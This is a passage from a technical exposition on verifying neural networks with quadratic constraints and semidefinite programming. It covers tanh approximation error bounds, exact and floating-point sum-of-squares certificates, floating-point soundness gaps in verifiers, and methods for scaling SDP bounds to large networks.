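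where ξ is some point of the piece that depends on x. Chebyshev nodes crowd towards the ends of the piece. *Continuum and Discrete Initial-Boundary-Value Problems and Einstein's Field Equations* (2012) explains that this placement makes the largest value of the product as small as possible. On a piece of width w, that value is w⁸/2¹⁵, so if the eighth derivative never exceeds M in absolute value,

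$$\varepsilon = \frac{M}{8!}\cdot\frac{w^8}{2^{15}}.$$

The Taylor polynomial of the same degree around the midpoint has the same kind of bound, but 128 times as large.

To find M, one needs the eighth derivative. A formula of Kyrion's, which *Higher-order tangent and secant numbers, special-value integrals, and a common zero attractor* (2026) reproduces, gives

$$\tanh^{(8)}(x) = y\left(-128S+8064S^2-40320S^3+40320S^4\right),$$

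with y = tanh x and S = 1 − y². Since this is a polynomial in y, a bound on its size is itself an inequality about a polynomial in one variable, and the Markov–Lukács theorem applies to it.

On the piece [1, 2.5], the derivative is largest in absolute value at x = 1, where it is about −277. The width is 1.5, and 1.5⁸ is about 25.6, so

$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{277}{40320}\cdot\frac{25.6}{32768} \approx 0.0000054.$$

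On the right tail, the natural constant is 1. The error is largest at x = 6, where it is

$$1-\tanh 6 = \frac{2}{e^{12}+1} \approx 0.0000123.$$

The same calculation gives the errors on the other pieces. The left half of the domain is the mirror image.

| Piece | Approximation | Largest eighth derivative, in absolute value | Error bound ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | degree seven | 1,224 | 0.0000009 |
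| [1, 2.5] | degree seven | 277 | 0.0000054 |
| [2.5, 4] | degree seven | 1.5 | 0.00000003 |
| [4, 6] | degree seven | 0.16 | 0.00000003 |
| [6, 20] | constant 1 | not needed | 0.0000123 |

Khalife and colleagues also include in ε the error from rounding the coefficients of p.

The division into pieces is essential. For a single degree-seven interpolant on all of [−6, 6], the same formula gives an error bound of about 400, which is useless for a function that stays between −1 and 1. Because the bound contains w⁸, halving a piece reduces its error bound by a factor of at least 256.

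The band brings back the second variable, y, but we can remove it again. For a fixed x, q is a quadratic in y. If the coefficient c₂ of y² is zero or negative, q is smallest at one of the two edges of the band, so it is enough to prove that q(x, p(x) + ε) and q(x, p(x) − ε), both polynomials in x alone, are nonnegative. If c₂ is positive, q can be smaller between the edges, but by at most c₂ε², so we subtract c₂ε² from both polynomials before the proof. Khalife and colleagues search in both variables instead, so they do not have the guarantee of the one-variable theorem.

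### How the band uses up the margin

The band contains points that are not on the graph, and a candidate has to be nonnegative at those points too. Consider

$$q(x,y) = \tfrac14x^2+x+0.05-y,$$

a slightly raised version of the parabola constraint for the saturation. On the tanh graph, its smallest value is about 0.0068, at x = −1.79. The point lies in the piece [−2.5, −1], where ε is 0.0000054. The interpolant p may be ε above the curve, and the band extends another ε above p, so y can exceed tanh x by at most 2ε. As q falls by one for each unit of y, it loses at most 0.000011. It remains above 0.0067 on this part of the band, and a certificate exists.

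Lowering the constant from 0.05 to about 0.0432149 makes the parabola just touch the curve. The constraint still holds and is tighter. But the band extends past the parabola at the point of contact, where q is negative, so the proof fails. Raising the constant by 0.000011 is enough to restore the proof.

For a general candidate, the loss is at most 2ε times the largest value of

$$\left|\frac{\partial q}{\partial y}\right| = |2c_2y+c_3x+c_5|$$

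over the band. The margin in the fit, which is 0.01 for tanh, can absorb this loss. On the tails, where 2ε is about 0.000025, the loss is less than 0.01 as long as q changes by less than about 400 per unit of y. The penalty on large coefficients helps to keep the rate of change down. But the fit guarantees the margin only at samples without slack, so the searches on the ten pieces are still necessary.

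Two of the standard hand-derived constraints have no slack. With the constant 1 on the right tail, the band reaches y = 1.0000123, where 1 − y² is about −0.000025, so the output bound 1 − y² ≥ 0 fails the band test even though tanh satisfies it for every x. Khalife and colleagues add this bound to the family without a search, since it follows from tanh staying between −1 and 1.

The sector constraint y(x − y) ≥ 0 fails the band test at x = 0, where it reduces to −y² ≥ 0. Only y = 0 satisfies this, but the band also contains other values of y. Adding 2 × 10⁻⁸ to the left-hand side would make the constraint pass, so the band test requires loosening it only very slightly.

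## Rounding errors and machine-checked proofs

The certificates in the previous section were exact identities, but an SDP solver finds only approximate ones. It computes in floating point, usually with about 16 significant digits, and stops before reaching an exact solution. Martin-Dorel and Roux (2017), in *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations*, explain that most solvers start from a matrix that has no negative eigenvalues but does not satisfy the linear equations, then adjust it until the equations nearly hold. The remaining error in the equations, called the residual, is typically around 10⁻⁸. Rounding can also leave the matrix with a slightly negative eigenvalue, in which case it does not give a sum of squares.

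A solver can therefore report success on a false inequality. On the left piece of the saturation, the parabola constraint x²/4 + x − y ≥ 0 reduces to (x/2 + 1)² ≥ 0. Lowering its constant by 10⁻⁹ makes it false at x = −2. But the matrix of the original square matches the new polynomial to within 10⁻⁹ in every coefficient, so a solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ could return it as a solution. Even an error this small can matter, because the SDP for a whole network multiplies each constraint by a weight with no upper limit.

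### Rounding to an exact proof

*Sums of squares in Macaulay2* (2018) describes one remedy, due to Peyrl and Parrilo. The method rounds every entry of the solver's matrix to a rational number and then projects the result onto the set of matrices that reproduce the polynomial exactly.

Take x⁴ + 1 with the monomials 1, x and x². The coefficient of x² is Q₂₂ + 2Q₁₃, which must be zero. Suppose the solver returns Q₂₂ = 0.667 and Q₁₃ = −0.332, with the other entries correct. Rounding to two decimals gives 0.67 and −0.33, so the coefficient is 0.01. The projection changes the matrix as little as possible, which means spreading this error equally over the three entries that contribute to it (Q₁₃ appears twice). Subtracting 1/300 from each gives exactly 2/3 and −1/3, and the certificate is

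$$x^4+1 = \left(x^2-\tfrac13\right)^2+\tfrac23x^2+\tfrac89.$$

The projection can introduce a negative eigenvalue, so the method ends with an exact check. *On Exact Reznick, Hilbert-Artin and Putinar's Representations* (2018) describes this check as an LDLᵀ factorisation, a form of Gaussian elimination that needs no square roots and so works in fractions. Here it gives 1, 2/3 and 8/9 as the weights of the three squares.

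Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of the solver's matrix and d the matrix's distance from the set of exact matrices, measured as the square root of the sum of squared differences between entries. The method succeeds if rounding moves the matrix by less than √(λ² − d²). The shortest path from the solver's matrix to the set is perpendicular to the set, and rounding can only shift the path's end point within the set, by no more than it moved the matrix. By Pythagoras's theorem, the final matrix is therefore less than λ away from the solver's. No eigenvalue can change by more than that distance, so all of them stay positive.

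The guarantee requires λ to be larger than d. *Certification of Bounds of Non-linear Functions* (2013) notes that the method fails when the SDP is not strictly feasible, which here means that every exact matrix has a zero eigenvalue. The fractions can also become very long. *Certified bounds on optimization problems in quantum theory* (2025), a recent application, points out that every floating-point number is already an exact rational, so rounding is optional and its practical benefit is to simplify the fractions.

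### Comparing the residual with the smallest eigenvalue

An exact matrix is unnecessary if the approximate one has enough room for error. Consider the raised parabola constraint from the previous section, x²/4 + x + 0.05 − y ≥ 0. On the left piece of the saturation, its left-hand side is p(x) = x²/4 + x + 1.05. Suppose that, for the monomials 1 and x, a very inaccurate solver returns

$$Q=\begin{bmatrix}1.0501&0.4999\\0.4999&0.2502\end{bmatrix}.$$

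This matrix represents 0.2502x² + 0.9998x + 1.0501, which is not p. The matrix that would correct it is

$$E=\begin{bmatrix}-0.0001&0.0001\\0.0001&-0.0002\end{bmatrix}.$$

No entry of E exceeds δ = 0.0002 in absolute value, so for any vector v, vᵀEv is at least −δ(|v₁| + |v₂|)², which is at least −2δ‖v‖². Adding E to Q therefore lowers the smallest eigenvalue by at most 2δ = 0.0004. The smallest eigenvalue of Q is about 0.0099, so every eigenvalue of Q + E is positive and p is a sum of squares.

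By the same argument, the drop for an s×s matrix is at most sδ. Martin-Dorel and Roux recompute δ rigorously, because the solver's error report also comes from floating-point arithmetic. They subtract sδ from the diagonal and attempt a Cholesky factorisation, which fails by reaching the square root of a negative number if the resulting matrix has a negative eigenvalue. In the example, the numbers under the two square roots are 1.0497 and about 0.0117, so the factorisation succeeds.

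The factorisation also has rounding errors. A theorem by Siegfried Rump gives a further amount to subtract from the diagonal to cover them. For matrices with up to 1,000 rows and entries around 1, this amount is at most 10⁻¹⁰, which is negligible compared with sδ, at about 10⁻⁵.

For a certificate with multipliers, one can apply the test to each multiplier's matrix and then treat those matrices as exact. All the remaining error is then in σ₀, the sum of squares that is not multiplied by a constraint.

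This test usually proves only inequalities that hold with some margin. Without the added 0.05, the exact matrix for the left piece has eigenvalues 0 and 1.25, and the test fails for any nonzero δ. The margin in Khalife and colleagues' fit is helpful here as well. If a candidate is strictly positive on a bounded piece, one can subtract a small multiple of the sum of all squared monomials and still have a positive polynomial. Putinar's theorem gives a certificate for what remains, and adding the subtracted squares back makes every eigenvalue of σ₀'s matrix positive. (The multipliers can gain room in the same way.)

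### Proof assistants and SMT solvers

A program that performs these checks may contain bugs. A proof assistant such as Rocq, formerly called Coq, reduces this risk by accepting a theorem only after a small trusted program has checked every step. Rocq can easily check an exact rational certificate by expanding both sides and comparing them, though long fractions can make this slow.

Martin-Dorel and Roux instead proved the eigenvalue test correct in Coq and ran it there. Their tool, ValidSDP, gets the matrix from an ordinary solver, but its proofs do not depend on the solver being correct. In their benchmark of 42 polynomial problems, at least three of them false, ValidSDP proved 27. For eight of these, it was the only tool that found a proof, although some of the other tools could not accept every problem. An earlier method based on exact fractions proved two problems that ValidSDP could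 not.

Running the check inside Coq commonly made the process 10 to 50 times slower, mostly because Coq had to emulate floating-point arithmetic. Bertholon, Martin-Dorel and Roux later added native floating-point numbers to Coq (*Primitive Floats in Coq*, 2019).

Khalife and colleagues proved their saturation constraints in Rocq, independently of the sum-of-squares search. They also verified the saturation and tanh constraints in Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs that turns claims into logical formulas. The SMT solvers Z3 and Alt-Ergo then proved those formulas. These checks matter because the paper describes no rational rounding or eigenvalue test for its sum-of-squares certificates. The evidence is weaker for tanh than for saturation because the paper does not explain how the Frama-C formulas represented tanh.

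Rocq could probably handle tanh too. Martin-Dorel and Roux mention CoqInterval, a Rocq library for proving inequalities that involve transcendental functions, especially inequalities in one variable such as q(x, tanh x) ≥ 0.

Each of these proofs applies only to the exact coefficients it uses. If someone proves a candidate and then rounds its coefficients to four decimals for the network calculation, the rounded version needs its own proof. It is safer to round the coefficients before proving the candidate.

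### From a valid constraint to a valid bound

Even after every constraint is proved, it remains to show that the bound computed for the whole network is correct in real arithmetic, and that the deployed network, which computes in floating point, obeys that bound.

Khalife and colleagues solved the network SDP with MOSEK, a commercial solver, through the modelling tool YALMIP. This SDP combines the constraints into a symmetric matrix M such that

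$$2(f-b) \le v^{\mathsf T}Mv,$$

where f is the output, b is the proposed upper bound, and v contains the network's inputs, all the neurons' outputs and the constant 1. If M has no positive eigenvalues, then f ≤ b. If rounding leaves M with a largest eigenvalue μ slightly above zero, the inequality still gives

$$f \le b+\tfrac12\mu\|v\|^2.$$

The largest tanh networks in Khalife and colleagues' benchmark have 40 inputs and 384 neurons. All the inputs and neuron outputs lie in [−1, 1], so ‖v‖² is at most 425. To make the bound rigorous, one would have to replace any negative multipliers with zero, recompute M with rigorous error bounds, and bound μ with a Cholesky test. With μ = 10⁻⁸, one would then raise the bound by about 0.000002. The multipliers and b determine M directly, so there is no polynomial identity to repair. Khalife and colleagues do not report such a correction, though they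 confirmed their bounds for one controller network with α,β-CROWN.

Other researchers have applied machine-checked proofs to whole networks. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built a certified checker for the proofs that the verifier Marabou produces, so users do not have to trust Marabou's own code.

### When the deployed network computes in floating point

In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A neuron that adds many terms can therefore return different results on hardware that adds them in different orders, and a bound proved for the network in real arithmetic might not hold for any of those results.

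Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit this gap. They used brightness-adjusted images and five implementations of each network to test robustness claims by MIPVerify, a verifier meant to give exact answers. In 82 of 320 cases, they found an image that refuted the claim. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports violations of other robustness certificates for unaltered test images.

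Loose bounds give some accidental protection against false certificates. CROWN certified 29 of Jia and Rinard's 32 original digit images but none of the adjusted versions. But when Jia and Rinard could also choose the network, they made CROWN certify one that was not robust.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found the same pattern with a certifier that uses Lipschitz constants. The certifier is formally proved correct and calculates exactly, but it assumes that the network does too. For three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only for perturbations of size 0.000002 or less. At the usual perturbation sizes, a search among ordinary images found none. But when an attacker could set the weights to amplify rounding errors, Murray refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates for images of handwritten digits and 7.9% of those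 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The altered networks were almost as accurate as the originals.

The problem affects more than one type of verifier. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved that a correct bound for a network in real arithmetic may not hold for the deployed network. Every verifier they tested failed at least one of their tests.

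Jia and Rinard warn against proving robustness for a slightly larger perturbation than required, since nothing guarantees that the extra amount covers the rounding error. Murray instead keeps the Lipschitz constant of the real-arithmetic network and separately bounds how far the floating-point outputs can deviate from the real-arithmetic outputs over the whole set of perturbed inputs. Murray proved the theory in Rocq. The certifier is a separate program without such a proof, and it takes milliseconds per input. The theory covers ReLU but not tanh, because it assumes that the computer evaluates the activation function without rounding.

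Another approach is to verify the network's program code, including its floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight general-purpose program verifiers on 912 such tasks. None answered more than 375 correctly, and one, PeSCo, wrongly declared between 10 and 27 properties true, depending on how the test modelled the mathematical library functions. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, address finite precision in networks that control physical systems, where safety must hold indefinitely.

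For a small network, one can bound the rounding error by hand. In the two-neuron ReLU example, the proved bound on the output is about 2.41 and the limit is 2.5. Rounding in the three single-precision additions changes the output by less than a millionth, so the computed output also stays below the limit.

Khalife and colleagues leave floating-point errors to future work, but their proof for tanh is a starting point. They prove that each fitted candidate holds on a band around the curve, so it also holds for any computed value of tanh inside that band. Widening the band by the known error of the tanh routine would make the constraint valid for the computed function.

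The weighted sums would need a separate error bound. For a neuron with 64 inputs in single precision, the standard bound is about 0.000004 times the sum of the terms' absolute values, barring overflow and underflow. The bound holds for whatever order the hardware adds the terms in, but the verifier must be given the precision.

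## From constraints on neurons to a bound on the network

A verified constraint describes a single neuron, so bounding a network's output requires combining the constraints of all its neurons. The S-procedure does this by adding them with nonnegative weights. Fazlyab and colleagues worked out this step for networks, and Khalife and colleagues reuse it with their fitted constraints.

### The matrix inequality

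Put the network's inputs, the outputs of all its neurons and the constant 1 into one long vector:

$$v = (u,\; y^1,\; \dots,\; y^L,\; 1).$$

The vector can leave out the neurons' inputs, because each of them is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, and so a linear function of v. Every neuron therefore has a matrix E with three rows such that Ev = (x, y, 1). The first row holds the neuron's weights and bias, the second picks out y, and the third picks out the constant. If Q is the 3×3 matrix of a quadratic constraint, then

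$$q(x,y) = (Ev)^{\mathsf T} Q\,(Ev) = v^{\mathsf T}\left(E^{\mathsf T} Q E\right)v.$$

This turns the constraints on every neuron in every layer into quadratic forms in the same vector. The input set can be described the same way. If each input uⱼ lies in [−1, 1], then 1 − uⱼ² ≥ 0 for every j, and the left side is a quadratic form in v with some matrix Pⱼ.

The last ingredient is the claim to be proved. Choose a direction a in the space of outputs and a proposed bound b. The quantity 2(aᵀf(u) − b) is linear in v, so it equals vᵀM_out(b)v for a matrix whose only nonzero entries are in the last row and column. Now add everything up:

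$$M = \sum_j \tau_j P_j + \sum_k \sum_r \lambda_{k,r}\, E_k^{\mathsf T} Q_r E_k + M_{\text{out}}(b),$$

where k runs over the neurons and r over the constraints on each one. If all the multipliers τ and λ are nonnegative and M has no positive eigenvalues, then aᵀf(u) ≤ b for every allowed input u.

Take any allowed input u, run the network on it, and let v be the resulting vector. Since M has no positive eigenvalues, vᵀMv ≤ 0. The first sum is nonnegative because u is in the input set, and the second is nonnegative because each pair (x, y) lies on the graph of the activation function. The remaining term, 2(aᵀf(u) − b), must therefore be zero or negative.

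The matrix M depends linearly on the multipliers and on b, so a solver can use a single SDP to look for both the smallest provable b and the multipliers that prove it.

### One neuron, two families of constraints

As an example, we bound y − x for one saturation neuron with x in [−5, 5]. The true maximum is 4, at x = −5, where y = −1. Here v is (x, y, 1), and the input set gives 25 − x² ≥ 0.

Start with the generic constraints y(x − y) ≥ 0 and 1 − y² ≥ 0. The best bound they can prove is 5:

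$$5-y+x = 0.1(25-x^2)+0.2\,y(x-y)+\left[0.1(x+5-y)^2+0.1y^2\right].$$

Every term on the right is nonnegative, so y − x ≤ 5. No choice of multipliers can prove a smaller bound, because the point (−5, 0) satisfies all three inequalities and has y − x = 5. The saturation never produces that point, but a proof that uses only these inequalities cannot rule it out.

Now replace the first constraint with (y + 1)(x − y) ≥ 0, the sector centred at the lower corner of the graph. At x = −5 it allows no y above −1, which removes the false point, and the bound drops to the true maximum:

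$$\begin{aligned}
4-y+x ={}& 0.1(25-x^2)+0.5(y+1)(x-y)+0.5(1-y^2)\\
&+\left[0.1(x+5)^2-0.5(x+5)(y+1)+(y+1)^2\right].
\end{aligned}$$

The bracket is never negative, since it equals (y + 1 − (x + 5)/4)² + 0.0375(x + 5)². Multipliers of 0.1, 0.25 and 0 also prove the bound, so the proof with the new sector does not need 1 − y² ≥ 0.

In matrix form, the weights double because M_out represents twice the difference between the output and the bound. The result is

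$$M=\begin{bmatrix}-0.2&0.5&-0.5\\0.5&-2&0.5\\-0.5&0.5&-2\end{bmatrix}.$$

Multiplying M by the vector of the worst-case run, v = (−5, −1, 1), gives zero. This happens whenever the network attains the bound, because vᵀMv is then both at least and at most zero. An exact bound therefore gives M a zero eigenvalue, which rounding can easily make slightly positive. The eigenvalue correction in the previous section deals with this.

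### What the weighted sum loses

In the saturation example, the SDP bound equals the largest value of y − x over the region that the constraints allow. In general it can be larger, as it is for the two-neuron ReLU network from the first section. The constraints y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y(x − y) ≥ 0 describe ReLU exactly, so they allow only values that the network can actually produce, and f never exceeds 2. The SDP with these constraints still cannot prove an upper bound below 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41.

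To see why, consider two fictitious runs:

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs (u₁, u₂) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Neuron inputs (x₁, x₂) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Neuron outputs (y₁, y₂) | (1.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 1.71) |
| y₁(x₁ − y₁) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| y₂(x₂ − y₂) | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Neither run is possible, since each violates a constraint. But every constraint holds on average over the two runs, and y₁ + y₂ is 2.41 in both. The weighted sum of constraints is therefore nonnegative on average for any choice of multipliers. If M has no positive eigenvalues, vᵀMv is at most zero in both runs, so b must be at least 2.41. The bound from an SDP of this kind must cover sets of runs that satisfy the constraints only on average, as well as single runs that satisfy them. The single-neuron constraints for ReLU are already exact, so they cannot be tightened to fix this, though those for tanh can still be improved.

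The loss compounds with depth. Fazlyab and colleagues bounded the output of random ReLU networks with ten inputs, averaging over 100 networks for each depth:

| Hidden layers | Exact maximum | SDP bound | Linear-programming bound | SDP time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.81 | 0.8 s |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 7.62 | 8.3 s |
| 3 | not available | 11.1 | 50.6 | 34 s |
| 4 | not available | 47.7 | 369 | 79 s |
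| 5 | not available | 219 | 3,005 | 165 s |

The SDP bound is 5% above the exact value with one hidden layer and 24% above it with two. For deeper networks there is no exact value to compare it with, but the linear bound grows far faster with depth than the SDP bound does.

### Polytopes and safety checks

Each direction a gives one inequality, aᵀf(u) ≤ b, which confines the outputs to one side of a plane. Combining the inequalities from several directions gives a polytope that contains the output set. For a network with two outputs, the four directions along the axes give a rectangle, and adding four diagonal directions cuts off its corners. Khalife and colleagues used 180 directions in each plane for one controller network. Each direction needs its own SDP, but the SDPs can be solved in parallel.

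A polytope built this way is convex, so if the true output set is a ring or a crescent, the polytope also includes the ring's hole or the crescent's hollow, however many directions are used. Fazlyab and colleagues also show how to compute a small ellipsoid around the outputs by solving one larger optimisation problem instead of many smaller ones.

A safety check can use a fixed b instead of finding the smallest one. If the requirement is cᵀf(u) ≤ d, one sets a = c and b = d and uses a solver to look for nonnegative multipliers that leave M without positive eigenvalues. This is a feasibility problem, and any solution proves the requirement. A requirement with several inequalities takes one such problem for each. For example, proving that a ten-class image classifier keeps its label requires comparing the score of the correct class with each of the other nine. If the solver finds no multipliers,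 the result is "unknown".

The output quantity can also involve the network's inputs, since v contains them. Fazlyab and colleagues used this to study a controller with 32 and 16 neurons in its two hidden layers, where the system's next state depends on both its current state and the network's output. By bounding the next state, they proved that if the current state lies in the box where both coordinates are between −0.65 and 0.65, the next state does too. A system that starts in the box therefore never leaves it.

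### The domain condition

The proof of the matrix inequality requires every constraint to hold at every pair (x, y) that can occur. So if a constraint has been verified only on a bounded domain, each neuron's preactivation bounds must lie inside that domain.

Breaking this condition can do more than make a bound slightly wrong. The constraint (y − 0.049x)(x − y) ≥ 0 holds for tanh on [−20, 20]. Suppose someone applies it to a neuron whose input ranges from 30 to 40. It then requires y to be at least 1.47, while the output bound requires y to be at most 1, so no pair satisfies both. The weighted sum

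$$(y-0.049x)(x-y)+14(1-y^2)+0.5(x-30)(40-x)$$

is below −8 for all real x and y. Multiplying the three weights by a large enough number makes this negative sum outweigh any output term. The SDP is then feasible for every b, and the verifier would certify that the neuron's output is at most −1,000.

Khalife and colleagues checked the condition with interval arithmetic. In all the tanh networks they tested, the resulting preactivation bounds were within [−20, 20]. The bounds have to come from a method that does not rely on the constraint being checked, or the argument is circular. Interval arithmetic meets this requirement, as does an SDP that uses only the constraints of earlier layers, once those layers have passed the check.

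If a neuron's bounds leave the domain, the simplest option is to give that neuron the global constraints y(x − y) ≥ 0 and 1 − y² ≥ 0, which works because different neurons can use different families of constraints. The user can also try to prove the fitted candidates on a larger domain, or split the input set into pieces with narrower bounds.

### Why the cost grows

The matrix M has one row for each network input, one for each neuron and one for the constant. For the largest tanh networks in Khalife and colleagues' benchmark, with 40 inputs and 384 neurons, M is 425×425 and has 90,525 distinct entries. Nine constraints per neuron add 3,456 multipliers, while the two generic constraints add 768.

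Most SDP solvers use interior-point methods. In each iteration, they factorise matrices the size of M, which takes about n³ operations for n rows. They also solve a linear system with roughly one unknown per multiplier, which takes about m³ operations for m multipliers. Going from two to nine constraints per neuron therefore multiplies the number of operations in the second step by about 90. The measured time on the largest networks increased by less, from about 18 seconds to 378.

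Published estimates of the running time differ widely. *(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) gives n³ per iteration. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) quotes n⁶, with memory of n⁴. The n⁶ and n⁴ figures match a linear system whose number of unknowns grows like n², as it does when constraints link every pair of neurons.

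### Splitting the matrix

A constraint on a neuron in layer ℓ involves only that neuron's output, the outputs of layer ℓ − 1 and the constant. The entries of M that would link layers further apart are all zero, and a solver can use this to replace one large eigenvalue condition with several small ones. A three-variable example shows how:

$$-\begin{bmatrix}1&1&0\\1&2&1\\0&1&1\end{bmatrix} = -\begin{bmatrix}1&1&0\\1&1&0\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix}-\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0&1&1\\0&1&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

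Neither matrix on the right has a positive eigenvalue, so their sum has none. Each has a nonzero block of only two rows, and the two blocks share the middle entry.

This direction is obvious, and the useful theorem is its converse. If the pattern of nonzero entries is chordal, every matrix with that pattern and no positive eigenvalues splits in this way. The pattern can be drawn as a graph that links two variables whenever their entry may be nonzero. It is chordal if every loop of four or more variables has a link between two that are not neighbours in the loop. *Chordal and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial optimization* (2021) describes a layered network as a chain in which each block consists of two adjacent layers.

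The 425×425 matrix above splits into six blocks, the largest with 129 rows. Factorising the blocks takes about a sixth as much work as factorising the whole matrix, although the solver also has to compute how to divide the entries that neighbouring blocks share. The saving would be much smaller with only two hidden layers.

*Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification* (2022) proves that Fazlyab and colleagues' SDP has this structure and gives a decomposition that can verify the same properties. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) did the same for LipSDP in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*. On random networks with 5 to 50 layers, the decomposed LipSDP was much faster, especially beyond 20 layers, with no loss of accuracy. It also allows links between nearby neurons, but because of the LipSDP error described earlier, its Lipschitz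 bound is guaranteed to be valid only without them.

### Solving the SDP approximately

Because every entry of v is bounded, the eigenvalue correction from the previous section turns any nonnegative multipliers into a valid bound, even if they are not optimal. Better multipliers give a tighter bound.

Dathathri and colleagues built a solver on this principle. It adjusts the multipliers step by step to lower the corrected bound, and the user can stop it at any time. The difficult part of each step is finding the largest eigenvalue. Iterative methods can do this by repeatedly multiplying M by a vector, and each multiplication amounts to a few forward and backward passes through the network. The solver never has to store M, so its memory grows only linearly with the number of neurons, and it can run on the same hardware as the network itself. (These methods approach the largest eigenvalue from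 below, so the final bound needs a separate, rigorous upper limit on it.)

The solver was tested on image classifiers that had not been trained with verification in mind. For one MNIST network, linear programming could prove 1% of test images robust, while the solver could prove 88%. For a CIFAR-10 network, the share rose from 6% to 40%.

Chordal splitting and this kind of solver both suit fitted constraints, because neither depends on where the quadratics come from. Khalife and colleagues don't report using either, so their running times could probably be improved without changing the constraints.

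### Linear bounds from an SDP

In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) took a different approach to large networks. They analytically derived better linear bounds from an SDP, then carried those bounds through the network as CROWN does. Their method is for ReLU networks whose input set is a ball, meaning all inputs within a Euclidean distance ρ of a given one.

Ordinary linear bounding first encloses the ball in a box. In n dimensions, the corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball, so the verifier covers much larger perturbations than necessary. For example, the usual lower bound for −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) on the disc of radius 1 is −x₁/2 − x₂/2 − 1. Since −ReLU(x) + x/2 equals −|x|/2, the constant subtracted only needs to be as large as the maximum of (|x₁| + |x₂|)/2. This maximum is 1 on the square but √2/2, or about 0.71, on the disc. With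 the smaller constant, the linear bound's minimum on the disc is −1.41, which is the function's true minimum. With the original constant, it is −1.71.

For a general layer, the SDP leads to a formula for the constant with one adjustable parameter, so the method adds one unknown per layer instead of a matrix. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with about 65,000 neurons, SDP-CROWN proved 63.5% of 200 test images robust, taking 73 seconds per image on average, while α-CROWN proved 2.5%. Attacks showed that at most 72.5% could be verified. However, Chiu and colleagues had trained these networks to have small Lipschitz constants, and multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants was enough to verify 47.5%.

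SDP-CROWN is less precise than a full SDP. On the one network small enough for a full SDP, the full SDP verified 53% of images in about 18 minutes each, and SDP-CROWN verified 32.5% in 2.5 seconds.

### The doubly non-negative relaxation

Zhang and colleagues try to remove the loss shown by the two fictitious runs. For a ReLU neuron, both y and y − x are nonnegative, so the product of any two such quantities is nonnegative, even when they belong to different neurons. In both runs, (y₁ − x₁)(y₂ − x₂) is about −0.21, so its average is also negative. Adding the constraint (y₁ − x₁)(y₂ − x₂) ≥ 0 rules out this pair of runs and brings the bound below 2.41. Zhang and colleagues use the same two neurons to illustrate how the allowed region shrinks.

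Adding all such products gives the doubly non-negative relaxation. Its unknown is a matrix of products, Z, which must have no negative eigenvalues or entries. Brown and colleagues proved in 2022 that the relaxation would be exact if Z also had to equal BBᵀ for some matrix B with no negative entries, but optimising over such matrices is NP-hard.

Solving the SDP with the extra constraints takes even more computing resources, so Zhang and colleagues write Z as YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns. The number of unknowns then grows linearly with the size of the network. In a test on artificial networks, the ordinary SDP solver ran out of memory with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons each, while the running time of the factored version grew much more slowly.

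The factored problem is no longer convex, which matters more here than it did for the multipliers. Even poor multipliers give a valid bound, but a poor Y gives only the value at one point of the relaxation, which may be on the wrong side of the true optimum. Using that value as a bound requires a proof that it is the relaxation's global optimum. The standard test fails because the extra constraints leave the multipliers undetermined, so Zhang and colleagues search for suitable multipliers with another SDP. That SDP is as large as the one they set out to avoid, and they leave a faster search to future work.

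On random ReLU networks with two inputs, the relaxation was nevertheless exact in all but two instances, and the factored version found the relaxation's optimum in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the architecture. But the networks were tiny and untrained, and the method relies on properties of ReLU that tanh lacks.

### Constraints on the whole network

The bound y − x ≤ 4 for the saturation neuron is itself a constraint on an input-output pair. The same idea works for a whole network. Choose a symmetric matrix Q_f and write M_f for the matrix that satisfies

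$$v^{\mathsf T}M_f v = \begin{bmatrix}u\\f(u)\\1\end{bmatrix}^{\mathsf T}Q_f\begin{bmatrix}u\\f(u)\\1\end{bmatrix}.$$

If subtracting M_f from the weighted sum of the input and neuron constraints leaves a matrix with no positive eigenvalues, the right-hand side is at least as large as that sum and therefore nonnegative. The network then satisfies the quadratic constraint with matrix Q_f on its input set. Fazlyab and colleagues note this for constraints that hold for all inputs.

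Such a summary is useful when the network is part of a larger system. Khalife and colleagues' controller has 27 inputs, 128 neurons and 4 outputs. An analysis that keeps every neuron needs a vector with 156 entries, while one that uses only a constraint on the whole network needs 32. However, later proofs cannot use details of the network that the summary omits.

Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020), in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, certify constraints on pairs of runs. Write Δu for the difference between two inputs and Δf for the difference between the outputs. One such constraint is

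$$L^2\|\Delta u\|^2-\|\Delta f\|^2 \ge 0,$$

which states that L is a Lipschitz constant on the chosen input set. Others can prove that a network controller brings a system back to its resting state.

For each neuron, Hashemi and colleagues use the smallest and largest slope of the activation function between its preactivation bounds. For tanh on [1, 3], these slopes are about 0.01 and 0.42, a much narrower range than the global one from 0 to 1. The domain condition applies here too, since the slopes must cover every input the neuron can receive. Khalife and colleagues' fitted constraints cannot directly replace these slopes, because each constraint describes a single point of the graph, while a Lipschitz bound requires a constraint on the difference between two points.

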